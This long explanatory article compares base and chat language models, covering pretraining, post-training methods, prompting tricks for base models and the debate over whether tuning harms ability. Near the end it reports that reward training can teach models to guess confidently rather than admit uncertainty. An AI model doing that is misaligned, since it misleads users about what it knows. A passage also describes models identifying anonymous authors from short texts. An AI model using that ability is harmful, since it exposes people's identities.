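# Base models and chat models: ease of use and capability

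## What base models and chat models are

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict text. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer a user; many papers call it an instruct model or an aligned model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat models, and most people who use AI have never used a base model. Some developers, including Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, publish both versions of a model, so anyone can give both the same prompt and compare the responses.

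In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained several open chat models, shows how a base model and a chat model built on it continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models named George W. Bush. The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, and the fact that 2009 was a common year starting on a Thursday. The chat model, Tülu 3 405B, gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

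### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word is usually one token, a rare word several. For any run of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. During pretraining, developers run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, and adjust its weights to lower one number, the loss:

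loss = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token N | all earlier tokens)]

The loss is the average negative log of the probability that the network gave to each token that actually came next. If that probability is 0.8, the token adds 0.22 to the sum being averaged (using natural logarithms). If it is 0.01, the token adds 4.6.

This loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the training text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that some opening continues with "yes" in 70% of the training text and with "no" in 30%. A network that predicts "yes" at 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 there. One that predicts "yes" at 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is very large whenever the text continues with "no". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out why this is awkward. A developer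 may want a model to know about a misconception that half of people hold, but certainly doesn't want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers about the subject.

Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, a late stage on selected data such as mathematics, code and question-answer text. The resulting model is still a base model in the usual sense.

To write text, software draws a token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens from most to least likely. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them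 unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.99 and 0.01, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

### From base model to chat model

Post-training is the set of stages that turn a base model into a chat model. The recipe that became standard comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3.

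It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developers train the network to predict those responses. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. The Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million examples, most of which other language models had written. The loss is the same next-token loss as in pretraining, but the developers count it only on the tokens of the response, so the network isn't trained to predict what users write.

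Each example sits inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers that show where a user's message starts and ends and where the assistant's reply begins. When someone types a question into a chat product, the software wraps it in the same markers and adds the one that opens the assistant's turn. The network then generates text until it produces the marker that closes the turn. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, explain that this works so well because the markers rarely occur in pretraining text, and in the fine-tuning data a successful response always follows them. The tuned network's most likely continuation after the marker is therefore a helpful answer. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka warns that a chat model can do much worse when the software uses the wrong template, even if the visible wording of the prompt is fine.

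Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. It rests on the fact that people find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. From the rankings they trained a reward model, a language model whose last layer they had replaced so that it outputs a single score for a prompt and response. Training sets the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts the comparison:

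probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

A gap of 1 point thus means people prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. The chat model then generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Left alone, this process goes wrong. The reward model is only accurate on the kind of text it has seen, and a network that chases its score will wander off into text where the score means little. The developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

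objective = average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's responses. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues add that without the penalty, the model could collapse onto a single high-reward answer. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has the same objective but trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Many open recipes now use it in place of full RLHF.

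The newest of the main stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name. It keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known solution or running a program against a set of tests. In the form that *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out, a response earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, minus the same penalty for drift. Developers rely on RLVR to make reasoning models, which write long working before they answer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the training of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models and found that the reasoning versions averaged more than 10,000 tokens per attempt.

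### What the reward does to the probabilities

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for DPO:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After the multiplication, one divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. The objective can be rewritten as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the distribution in the formula. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the new model matches the formula.

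Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, a good one that the old model gives with probability 0.1 and a poor one that it gives with probability 0.9. The good one scores 1 point higher, and β is 0.25. The good response's weight relative to the poor one is then multiplied by exp(1/0.25) = exp(4), which is about 54.6. Its weight becomes 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.46, against 0.9 for the poor response, so the new model gives the good response with probability 5.46 / (5.46 + 0.9), or about 0.86.

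So the new model gives the good response six times in seven, even though the old model gave it one time in ten and people prefer it only about three times in four. The result depends heavily on β. The probability of the good response would be only 0.23 at β = 1, and above 0.999 at β = 0.1. The example also applies to RLVR, where the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1 by construction.

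Since the formula multiplies old probabilities, a response that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. No language model gives any response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a low starting probability only increases the reward a response needs to become likely. With β at 0.25, a response that starts at one in a million needs a reward about 3.5 points higher than the other responses to become as likely as all the others combined.

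The other consequence is that responses with slightly higher rewards crowd out the others. Responses with equal rewards keep their old ratio to one another, but small differences in reward change the odds a lot. If the reward model scores one phrasing half a point above another that is just as correct, the new model's odds of writing the first rather than the second rise by a factor of about 7.4.

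The formula describes an ideal optimiser that could set the probability of every response to every prompt separately. Real training differs from this in several ways. It works from samples, and a response that never appears in them is never rewarded, so in practice a sufficiently unlikely response is no different from an impossible one. But all prompts share one set of weights, so rewarding a habit on easy problems, such as checking one's working, can make it more common on hard problems where the model never earned a reward.

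The resulting distribution also depends on the training algorithm. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO? (2025)* analyses GRPO, a popular method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, and finds that it leads to a different distribution from the exponential one. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into their reinforcement learning to reverse drops in performance on some reading and translation tests, which added a term that the formula lacks.

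The largest gap is probably SFT. The "old" model in the formula is usually the network after SFT, and SFT itself has no penalty for drift. If a person or a stronger model writes a demonstration that the base model would almost never have produced, SFT still raises its probability. Later recipes also alternate SFT and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made RLVR famous, went through SFT on examples from an earlier model, then reinforcement learning, then SFT on about 800,000 samples, and then more reinforcement learning. A response's probability could rise a great deal over such a sequence.

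### One network, two claims to ability

For most models with published figures, pretraining takes nearly all of the computing. Ouyang and colleagues used about 65 petaflop/s-days to train the largest InstructGPT, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. DeepSeek used 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours for post-training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *mSFT* (2026) puts post-training's share at 0.3% to 0.5% for the OLMo 2 models.

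Reasoning models take more compute to post-train than chat models. In the GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues list for the final runs of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-training accounts for about 2% for the chat version and about 9% for the reasoning version. Those figures leave out failed runs and the generation of training data. Post-training's share looks larger still when measured in days, as *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training.

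Post-training no longer always uses less computing than pretraining. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, published by the coding company Cursor in February 2026, reports that the model's post-training used more computing than the pretraining of its base. Cursor says 85% of the computing for a later model, Composer 2.5, went into its own additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an open base. "The same network with better manners" is therefore a doubtful description of such models.

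Still, in most of the pairs studied, the base model and the chat model share nearly all of their training. User preference alone can't show which is more capable. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but hardly anyone would conclude that the smaller model knew more. Two models may also rank differently on single-try success than on success within many tries, which researchers call pass@k.

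There are four competing views on how base models compare with chat models. Some experienced users think that base models are harder to use but substantially smarter, and that tuning damages them. Many researchers think that tuning mostly exposes abilities the base model already has but seldom shows. Others, citing mainly large-scale reinforcement learning, think that tuning adds abilities the base model lacks. Chan and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unsound, because a base model's plausible continuation of a text is not an attempt to answer correctly.

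## Why base models are hard to use

### A question is also a piece of text

GPT-3 could do many language tasks, but users had to engineer their prompts carefully, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT. In one example, OpenAI asked both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 wrote more requests of the same kind, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." InstructGPT began to explain that people went to the moon.

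A base model that continues an instruction with another instruction is making a reasonable prediction. An instruction that stands alone on a web page often comes from a worksheet or a list of essay topics, where the next line is another item. Pretraining does not train the network to treat a question in its context as one it should answer.

Recent small models do the same. QSTN's *Guide*, which comes with a software package for running surveys on language models, puts a multiple-choice question to Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba. The question is what one would most enjoy doing on a quiet afternoon, with four options. The model continued with a remark about the percentage of people who choose each option, as if the question came from a write-up of a poll. With "Answer: (" added at the end of the prompt, the model wrote "A". (The guide set the temperature to zero only for the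 second run, so the added words may not account for the whole difference.)

A base model also has no fixed speaker. If the prompt is an interview, the model will write the interviewer's next question as readily as the guest's answer, because both belong to the document. It also hasn't learned to stop after an answer. Developers usually put a marker between documents in the pretraining data, so a base model can end a document, but few documents end right after someone answers a question. That is why Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida.

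### Imitating the author's skill

A prompt can also lower the quality of a response without changing its form. The web contains text by experts and text by people who are badly wrong. The wording often shows which kind of author wrote a passage, and a network that uses such clues predicts the next token better. A prompt that looks carelessly written therefore tends to get a careless continuation.

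In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's researchers tested this on Codex, a GPT model they had trained further on public code from GitHub, still by next-token prediction. They used 158 short Python problems, each with a written description and a set of tests. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that ends one step too early. They then gave Codex each problem in three ways: after three correct solutions to other problems, after three subtly wrong ones, and with no examples.

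Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding a comment that asked for correct code despite any earlier bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so even a neutral prompt didn't produce the best code the model could write.

The researchers considered another explanation, that buggy code is unusual and confuses the model. They thought this unlikely to matter much, since GitHub is full of code that runs but gives the wrong answer. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger versions of Codex still wrote more correct code after buggy examples than smaller versions did. The gap that grew with size was between each model's performance after buggy examples and its own performance on clean prompts.

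Chess makes it easier to see what happens inside the network, because players have numerical ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on the move records of 16 million online games, one character at a time. The records didn't include the players' ratings. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations nevertheless distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same kind of classifier on an untrained network. So the model had learned to estimate how good the players were, presumably because this helps to predict their next move.

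The model's estimate of the players' skill affected how well it played. From the normal starting position, it won 69.6% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. When each game began with 20 random moves, it won only 16.7%. Karvonen suggests that the model predicted the rest of such a game as if the players were weak. When he added to its activations a vector that separates strong players' games from weak players' games, the win rate after random openings rose to 43.2%, recovering about half of the drop. The other half may be due to the unfamiliar positions that random moves create, rather than to imitation of weak players.

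A network trained to imitate people can play far below what it has learned. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Maia-2, a chess network that predicts human moves and takes the player's rating as an input. The researchers collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when the rating is low and finds the best move when it is high. Classifiers for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, were about 96% accurate on its activations at every rating. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, with the best moves as targets. On held-out positions, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the network had the information needed for the good move even while it played badly. The test covers only positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a high rating, and Maia-2 isn't a text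 model.

Spelling mistakes, vague wording and sloppy examples in a prompt therefore make a base model's output worse. For the same reason, many prompts for base models present the text as the work of an expert.

### Drift and loops

A base model does not explicitly distinguish the user's words from its own earlier output. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a guide by users who work with base models through special interfaces, describes the result as a build-up of "weirdness". Generated text differs slightly in tone from the prompt, and the difference grows as the model continues from its own text.

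Even rare slips add up. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing an oddity that affects what follows, a 100-sentence text has an 87% chance of containing at least one. How much this matters depends on the genre. According to the guide, fiction can accommodate a strange turn, because the model can continue as if the author had meant it. In a scientific paper, one false claim makes the text look like a bad paper, so the model continues it as one. These are observations by experienced users rather than measurements, but they fit the results of the Codex experiment.

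Loops are an extreme case. Text that has already repeated itself twice, such as a chorus or a broken web page, is quite likely to repeat itself again, so each round makes the next more probable. A low temperature then makes the loop hard to leave. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 to starting another round and 0.05 to starting something new at the end of each round. At a temperature of 1, the loop lasts about 20 rounds on average. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of another round, from 19:1 to 361:1, so the loop lasts about 360 rounds on average, and at a temperature of zero it never ends.

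Raising the temperature helps only up to a point. *The Compleat Cybornaut* recommends settings between 0.5 and just above 1, and reports that output above 1.5 is gibberish for most purposes. Another remedy is a presence penalty, a setting that lowers the score of every token that has already appeared.

### One task, four prompts

Suppose a user wants a one-sentence summary of a newspaper paragraph about a town that is closing its bridge for repairs.

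The obvious prompt is the paragraph followed by "Summarise this paragraph in one sentence." A base model may well write a summary, but the instruction doesn't make a summary the most likely next text. A paragraph with an instruction under it looks like a reading exercise, so the model may instead write a second exercise, such as "What reasons does the council give?"

A document frame can make a summary by far the most likely continuation. The user presents the paragraph as an item in a weekly news digest, adds a line explaining that the editor sums up each story in one sentence, and ends the prompt with "In short:". The frame also implies a competent author, which addresses some of the trouble that Codex had. It doesn't set the exact length or level of detail, and the model will probably go on to the next story in the digest after the summary.

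Few-shot prompting settles the form. The user writes out three other paragraphs, each with a label and a summary, and puts the real paragraph last:

> Paragraph: [first example]
> Summary: [one sentence]
>
> (two more examples in the same form)
>
> Paragraph: [the paragraph about the bridge]
> Summary:

The examples show how long a summary should be and what it should leave out, which is hard to put into an instruction. (With a few sample conversations instead of summaries, the same method can get a base model to behave much like a chat assistant.) But someone has to write good examples, because the model will also copy any faults in them. The pattern also has no natural end, so after finishing the summary, the model is likely to write "Paragraph:" and invent another news story.

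The fourth prompt is the same text, but the user also sets a stop rule. The software ends generation at the first line break or as soon as the model writes "Paragraph:", so the model doesn't need to have learned when to stop. QSTN's guide uses a stop rule for its survey question. The prompt opens a bracket before the answer, and the software ends generation when the model closes it.

With all this in place, the user gets one sentence in the right form. It may still be a poor or false summary, and the usual remedy is to generate several and pick one.

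### Choosing among continuations

Running the same base model twice on the same prompt can produce quite different texts, and some users make use of this. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) described language models as "multiverse generators" and tested a writing interface for GPT-3 built on that idea. The best-known tool of this kind is Loom, by a pseudonymous researcher called janus.

In Loom, the user writes a prompt and the model generates several continuations, which the software displays as branches of a tree. The user picks a branch and generates again from its end. At any point the user can edit the text, change the temperature or go back to an earlier fork. *The Compleat Cybornaut* suggests generating five to ten continuations at each step near the start of a tree, and fewer than three further in. Working in branches is a good defence against drift because the user can drop a branch at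 the first odd sentence, before the model continues from it.

But every choice also adds information to the text. Choosing one of eight continuations adds at most 3 bits, since 2³ = 8. Ten such choices add at most 30 bits, enough to single out one text from about a billion.

The effect on quality can be just as large. Suppose that one continuation in five is good, that the user can recognise a good one, and that a text needs ten good steps in a row. Without selection, the chance of ten good steps is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the user of the same model can choose from eight continuations at each step, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, and the chance of ten good steps rises to about 16%.

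So a brilliant passage from a Loom session is the joint work of the model and the user who chose among its outputs. It shows that the model gives the passage a non-negligible probability, but not that the model would write such a passage unaided or could pick it out from the alternatives the user discarded. Comparing the passage with a chat model's first response would therefore credit the base model with the user's judgement. *The Compleat Cybornaut* counts this dependence on the user as an advantage, but adds that the process gets harder the less the user knows about the subject.

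### How far the prompt moves the score

Researchers who test base models can't pick the best answer by hand, so the choice of prompt matters even more to them. The Russian company Yandex published unusually detailed evidence of how much prompts matter when it released its base model in November 2026. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the quality and length of the worked examples in the prompt can substantially change base models' scores on reasoning tests. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, examples with longer working generally led to higher scores, though the size of the effect varied by model. Yandex therefore chose examples that gave consistently strong results across several models.

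On harder problems they dropped the examples altogether, because a short worked solution can keep the model's own working too short. This changed the ranking of the models. Yandex gives results for the programming test LiveCodeBench under both conditions, as the share of problems that a model solved in a single try:

| Base model | One worked example | No example |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 50.5% | 60.4% |
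| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.1% | close to zero |

The first three models score about the same with one example, but without it nearly 26 points separate the first from the third. The team also changed the sampling settings, using a temperature of zero with the example and a temperature of 1 with a presence penalty without it. DeepSeek's near-zero result doesn't reflect its ability in programming or mathematics, since the same model solved 80.7% of MATH-500 when it had five examples to follow.

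Examples can also change how a model interprets a question. Yandex's team trained some experimental versions on many machine-written questions and answers, then asked one of them, in somewhat ambiguous Russian, how long crows take to hatch their eggs. With no examples, it gave the number of eggs in a clutch. After one unrelated example, about the year the poet Pushkin was born, it described the breeding season. After two short examples, it gave the right answer, 18 to 19 days.

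The model made a similar mistake with questions about age. When asked how old the writer Lermontov was, it gave his age, 26, if the examples contained no dates, but gave his year of birth if the example mentioned Pushkin's. After the team reworded the training questions in many styles, both problems disappeared in the cases it tried. Some of a base model's sensitivity to prompts therefore comes from its training data and isn't a fixed property of next-token prediction.

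Base models can also fail when the prompt uses a chat template. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base with its chat version on open-ended questions such as "what fascinates you?" The base model produced gibberish when the prompt included chat markers, probably because they were rare or absent in its training data. The researchers had to give it plain text that began "Answer the following question." The chat version used the word "philosophy" in 34% of its responses and the base model in fewer than 9%. The researchers acknowledge that this result mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the different prompts. They suggest that a fairer test, which they hadn't tried, would give the base model a few examples in a matching format.

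### What SFT fixes and what it costs

SFT deals with most of these difficulties. The chat template and the demonstrations give the model a fixed speaker and teach it where to stop. Since nearly all the demonstrations are good, the default author becomes a competent assistant, and the user no longer has to invent one. In 2022, clever prompting of a base model didn't achieve as much, at least for ordinary users. OpenAI found that its contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3's prompt included a prefix meant to put it into an "instruction-following mode".

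Models still seem to imitate flawed context to some extent. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including three versions of ChatGPT, on completing code where programmers had previously made mistakes. The models wrote nearly as many buggy completions as correct ones, and 44% of the bugs were identical to the historical ones. GPT-4's accuracy was 12% on this code, compared with 30% on ordinary code. Part of that drop may be because people make mistakes where the code is difficult. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the identical bugs, which suggest that the models had either memorised the old code or learned the habits that produced it.

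Chat models are easier to use, but users lose much of their control over whose voice the model writes in. A base model will continue a ship's log, a hostile book review or a confused forum post in the voice of its author. A chat model can imitate these on request, but it does so as an assistant carrying out a task. Chat products also tend to hide the tools that make a base model manageable, such as the temperature setting and the ability to write the first words of the response.

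*The Compleat Cybornaut* reports that many people in its community strongly prefer base models for their breadth, creativity and flexibility, but it doesn't recommend them for everything. For example, it proposes generating many ideas with a base model and then developing the most promising ones with a tuned model, which it describes as better at logical reasoning and factual recall.

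## The view that base models are smarter and tuning damages them

The best-known people who hold this view had used GPT-3 for about two years before ChatGPT came out. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), janus, the creator of Loom, argued that a network trained to predict text is a simulator, which has no fixed goals and will continue any kind of document in the voice of any kind of author. Scott Alexander summarised the essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and added that ChatGPT was no more advanced than its predecessors and only hid their strangeness better.

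### What the holders claim

Nicholas Kees and janus developed this view in *Cyborgism* (2023), an essay on using base models to speed up AI safety research. They write that fine-tuning and RLHF often end up "collapsing those abilities, significantly narrowing what we can elicit". They are referring mostly to the range of base models, which can take on almost any character, reason from plainly false assumptions, and start afresh with each new prompt.

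They also say a base model is bad at pursuing a goal, staying coherent through a long document, staying tied to the real world and avoiding errors. They would rather have the user make up for these faults than train them away, because they think the training narrows the model's range too much.

Part of their argument is about variance. A company with a mass-market product needs its worst responses to be acceptable, while a researcher looking for ideas cares about the best ones, even if they are rare. Suppose readers rate a chat model's passages at 6 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a base model's at 5, with a standard deviation of 2. A user who takes the first passage does better with the chat model. But if the user generates eight passages from each and keeps the best, and the ratings follow a normal distribution, the expected rating is about 7.4 for the chat model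 and 7.8 for the base model. So a user who always picks from several outputs could find the base model smarter, even if most people find it worse.

Gwern Branwen, a writer who has published GPT-3 poetry and fiction since 2020, makes a stronger claim in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, that a chatbot's dull prose is only a lower bound on how well the model could write. Its developers trained it to be "boring & uncreative", so if the result is no worse than hackneyed, Gwern concludes, "the underlying model is much better". The argument for a lower bound is sound, but finding out how much better the base model is requires reading what base models write. Gwern doesn't extend the claim to every skill. The same essay describes GPT-4 as far better at programming than the GPT-3 of 2020.

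The boldest version of this view came from a forum user asking for impressions of GPT-4's base model. The user speculated that it might be "drastically more powerful" than the chat version for someone who knew how to use it.

The strong version of this view is that the base model is smarter overall, so a skilled user would get better work from it on most tasks. The weak version is that it is better at some things, such as fiction, unusual ideas or imitating a particular author. Kees, janus and Gwern mostly argue for the weak version, though their language sometimes suggests the strong one. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, which comes from the same community, recommends tuned models for logic and factual recall, which is hard to reconcile with the strong version.

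### The argument in premises

None of them sets the argument out formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Next-token prediction rewards a network for modelling every kind of author and topic in its training text, because who is writing, and about what, affects which word comes next.
2. Post-training rewards one persona, the helpful assistant, and a narrow family of styles.
3. Post-training therefore suppresses or erases much of what the network learned about everyone else.
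4. A skilled user can still reach all of this in the base model by writing the right prompt.

There is good evidence for the first premise, and the chess network that learned to estimate players' skill is a clear example. But training rewards modelling some authors more than others. A rare kind of author contributes few tokens to the average loss, so modelling one well lowers the loss only a little. Predicting a muddled author also lowers the loss as much as predicting a clear one.

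The second premise is about half right. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared English texts by language models with human originals on several dimensions of style. The base version of Llama 3.1 matched the human texts best overall. With a tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, some texts bunched at nearly the same point on a dimension when the originals did not. But a chat model can also play parts on request. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, given only a username and a forum. They then asked the same model who had written them. Among the 166 users whom it rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, it named the intended user from at least one of two imitations in 45% of cases. (A human reader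 might be harder to convince.)

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, in particular whether tuning suppresses certain responses or erases them. If tuning only makes them less likely, better prompts, more samples or a little retraining should bring them back. If it overwrites the weights that produced them, recovering them requires the base model. The formula for the penalised reward suggests suppression, but real training changes weights that all prompts share, so some loss is also possible.

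People who make the strong claim must also assume, though they seldom say so, that what tuning suppresses is worth more than what it adds. Much of a base model's range consists of imitating careless, confused or mistaken authors. Codex can imitate bad programmers, for example, and few users would mind losing that ability.

### Testimony on GPT-4 base

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 as a chat model and let a few researchers use the base model. One of them, janus, posted impressions later that year.

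Janus called GPT-4 base "unambiguously qualitatively much more intelligent" than code-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 base model. Code-davinci-002 had produced a lot of nonsense on technical subjects, whereas GPT-4 base mostly made small mistakes. Janus generated four 100-token continuations at each step, and often all four were correct and insightful, so janus was mainly choosing which direction to take. GPT-4 base also derived the core ideas of *Simulators* from a description of GPT models and an imitation of janus's voice. Earlier base models had needed a lot of steering to do this.

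This is strong praise, but it compares one base model with another. It shows that OpenAI's pretraining had improved, which nobody disputes. It isn't evidence that tuning made GPT-4 less intelligent.

Janus also found GPT-4 base harder to use than its predecessors. Older base models would continue past a contradiction in the prompt or turn it into a surreal story. GPT-4 base seemed to need every word of the prompt to belong to one coherent text. It continued flatly written prompts with dull text. A flaw that the text itself did not explain could disrupt its output, and several times it wrote a complaint that the text so far was gibberish and then ended the document. Janus could usually steer older models almost anywhere by choosing among continuations, but this sometimes failed with GPT-4 base.

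A better predictor should behave roughly this way, because the more accurately a network identifies the kind of document it is given, the more a single odd sentence changes its estimate. Larger versions of Codex were likewise more sensitive to buggy prompts. If this is right, the best outputs of a strong base model are the hardest to get, and people who try it only casually will underrate it.

The claim is also hard to check. Janus reported using the model in a deep, open-ended way only twice, and believed they had not yet seen its upper limit. Janus's estimate of that limit is therefore a guess based on a few sessions, though Janus has unusual experience with such models.

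### Guessing who wrote a text

Users of base models use the word "truesight" for a model's ability to infer a surprising amount about whoever wrote its prompt. The researcher Arun Jose described two cases with GPT-4 base. Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, tried it as a writing assistant, and the character the model was writing kept insisting that the text was Drexler's. A Haskell programmer gave it two paragraphs of an unfinished blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link that contained her name and led to the repository of her drafts.

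Janus then measured the effect by giving GPT-4 base a forum comment of about 300 words by Gwern, followed by "- comment by". The model assigned about 92% of the next-token probability to spellings of Gwern's name. After a comment by Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, it assigned her name about 6%, which was 1,098 times the probability it assigned her name after Gwern's comment. Davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff, gave the correct name a probability 66 times lower after Gwern's comment and 576 times lower after Barnes's.

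Gwern was easy to identify because he had written more than 11,000 comments on the forum. The public GPT-4, a chat model, also named him in all ten of another user's attempts. Given Barnes's comment, ChatGPT guessed famous people such as Sam Altman and Yann LeCun. Anthropic's Claude guessed people in her field, including two from her own organisation. It missed Barnes herself, but Jose thought its guesses might otherwise have been better than GPT-4 base's. Since the two chat models differed this much, ChatGPT's failure may have more to do with OpenAI's particular tuning than with tuning in general.

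A later trial was more favorable to base models. The blogger Dynomight gave an unpublished post to ten chat models, and only two named the author correctly. Five answered "Scott Alexander". When a reader tried the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, it wrote Dynomight's name with some extra letters. The view predicts this sort of result, but the trial used a single post, and nobody reported trying the chat version of the same Llama, so the difference may be due to pretraining rather than tuning.

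Newer chat models are much better at identifying writers from their text. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, 2026) that a chat model identified her from only 150 words. Desai and colleagues ran the first large test, using 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public. Without web access or a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. The figure was 76% for reviewers whose names the model rated as very familiar and zero for those it rated as unknown.

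So tuning hasn't erased author inference. One result suggests that some post-training helps. On comments by Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest, and models learn to reason at length in post-training. But Desai and colleagues tested no base models, so Fable's base model might do even better, or much worse.

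The best controlled comparison tested a simpler task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *Represented but misread* (2026), Laubrock gave six open base models and their tuned versions the same plain prompt with German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. He compared the probabilities of the answers "human" and "AI" and scored each model with d′, which is zero at chance and negative when a model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

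Tuning lowered d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), with a drop in 14 of 18 comparisons. The largest model, Gemma 3 12B, fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries. The base models weren't good judges either, with many scores close to zero. Classifiers that only counted words did far better than any model's answers.

Laubrock also trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal activations. These separated human from AI texts well in every model, tuned or not, so, at least for this task, tuning left the information in the models but suppressed its use in their answers. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt improved most of the models, but the tuned version still trailed its base in all five pairs that he tested this way.

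The same tuning improved a different judgement. Several base models were poor at saying whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, although their activations held the answer. After tuning, they got them right. These results make it hard to describe tuning as simply damage, but all six models were small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to frontier models.

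### An earlier checkpoint for philosophy

A newer version of the argument is against reinforcement learning on checkable answers rather than chat training as a whole. Inspecting Intelligence's *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* (2026) proposes that a copy of the model saved partway through training might be better at open-ended thinking than the finished model.

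The essay gives three ways heavy RLVR could hurt a model. It may narrow the model's range of ideas, so that asking the same question many times yields fewer distinct ones. It may also teach the model to stop admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, so guessing always scores better than admitting uncertainty. This would be especially harmful in philosophy, where a good answer is often that nobody knows or that the question is confused. Finally, it may make the writing worse, which the essay treats as the least important of the three.

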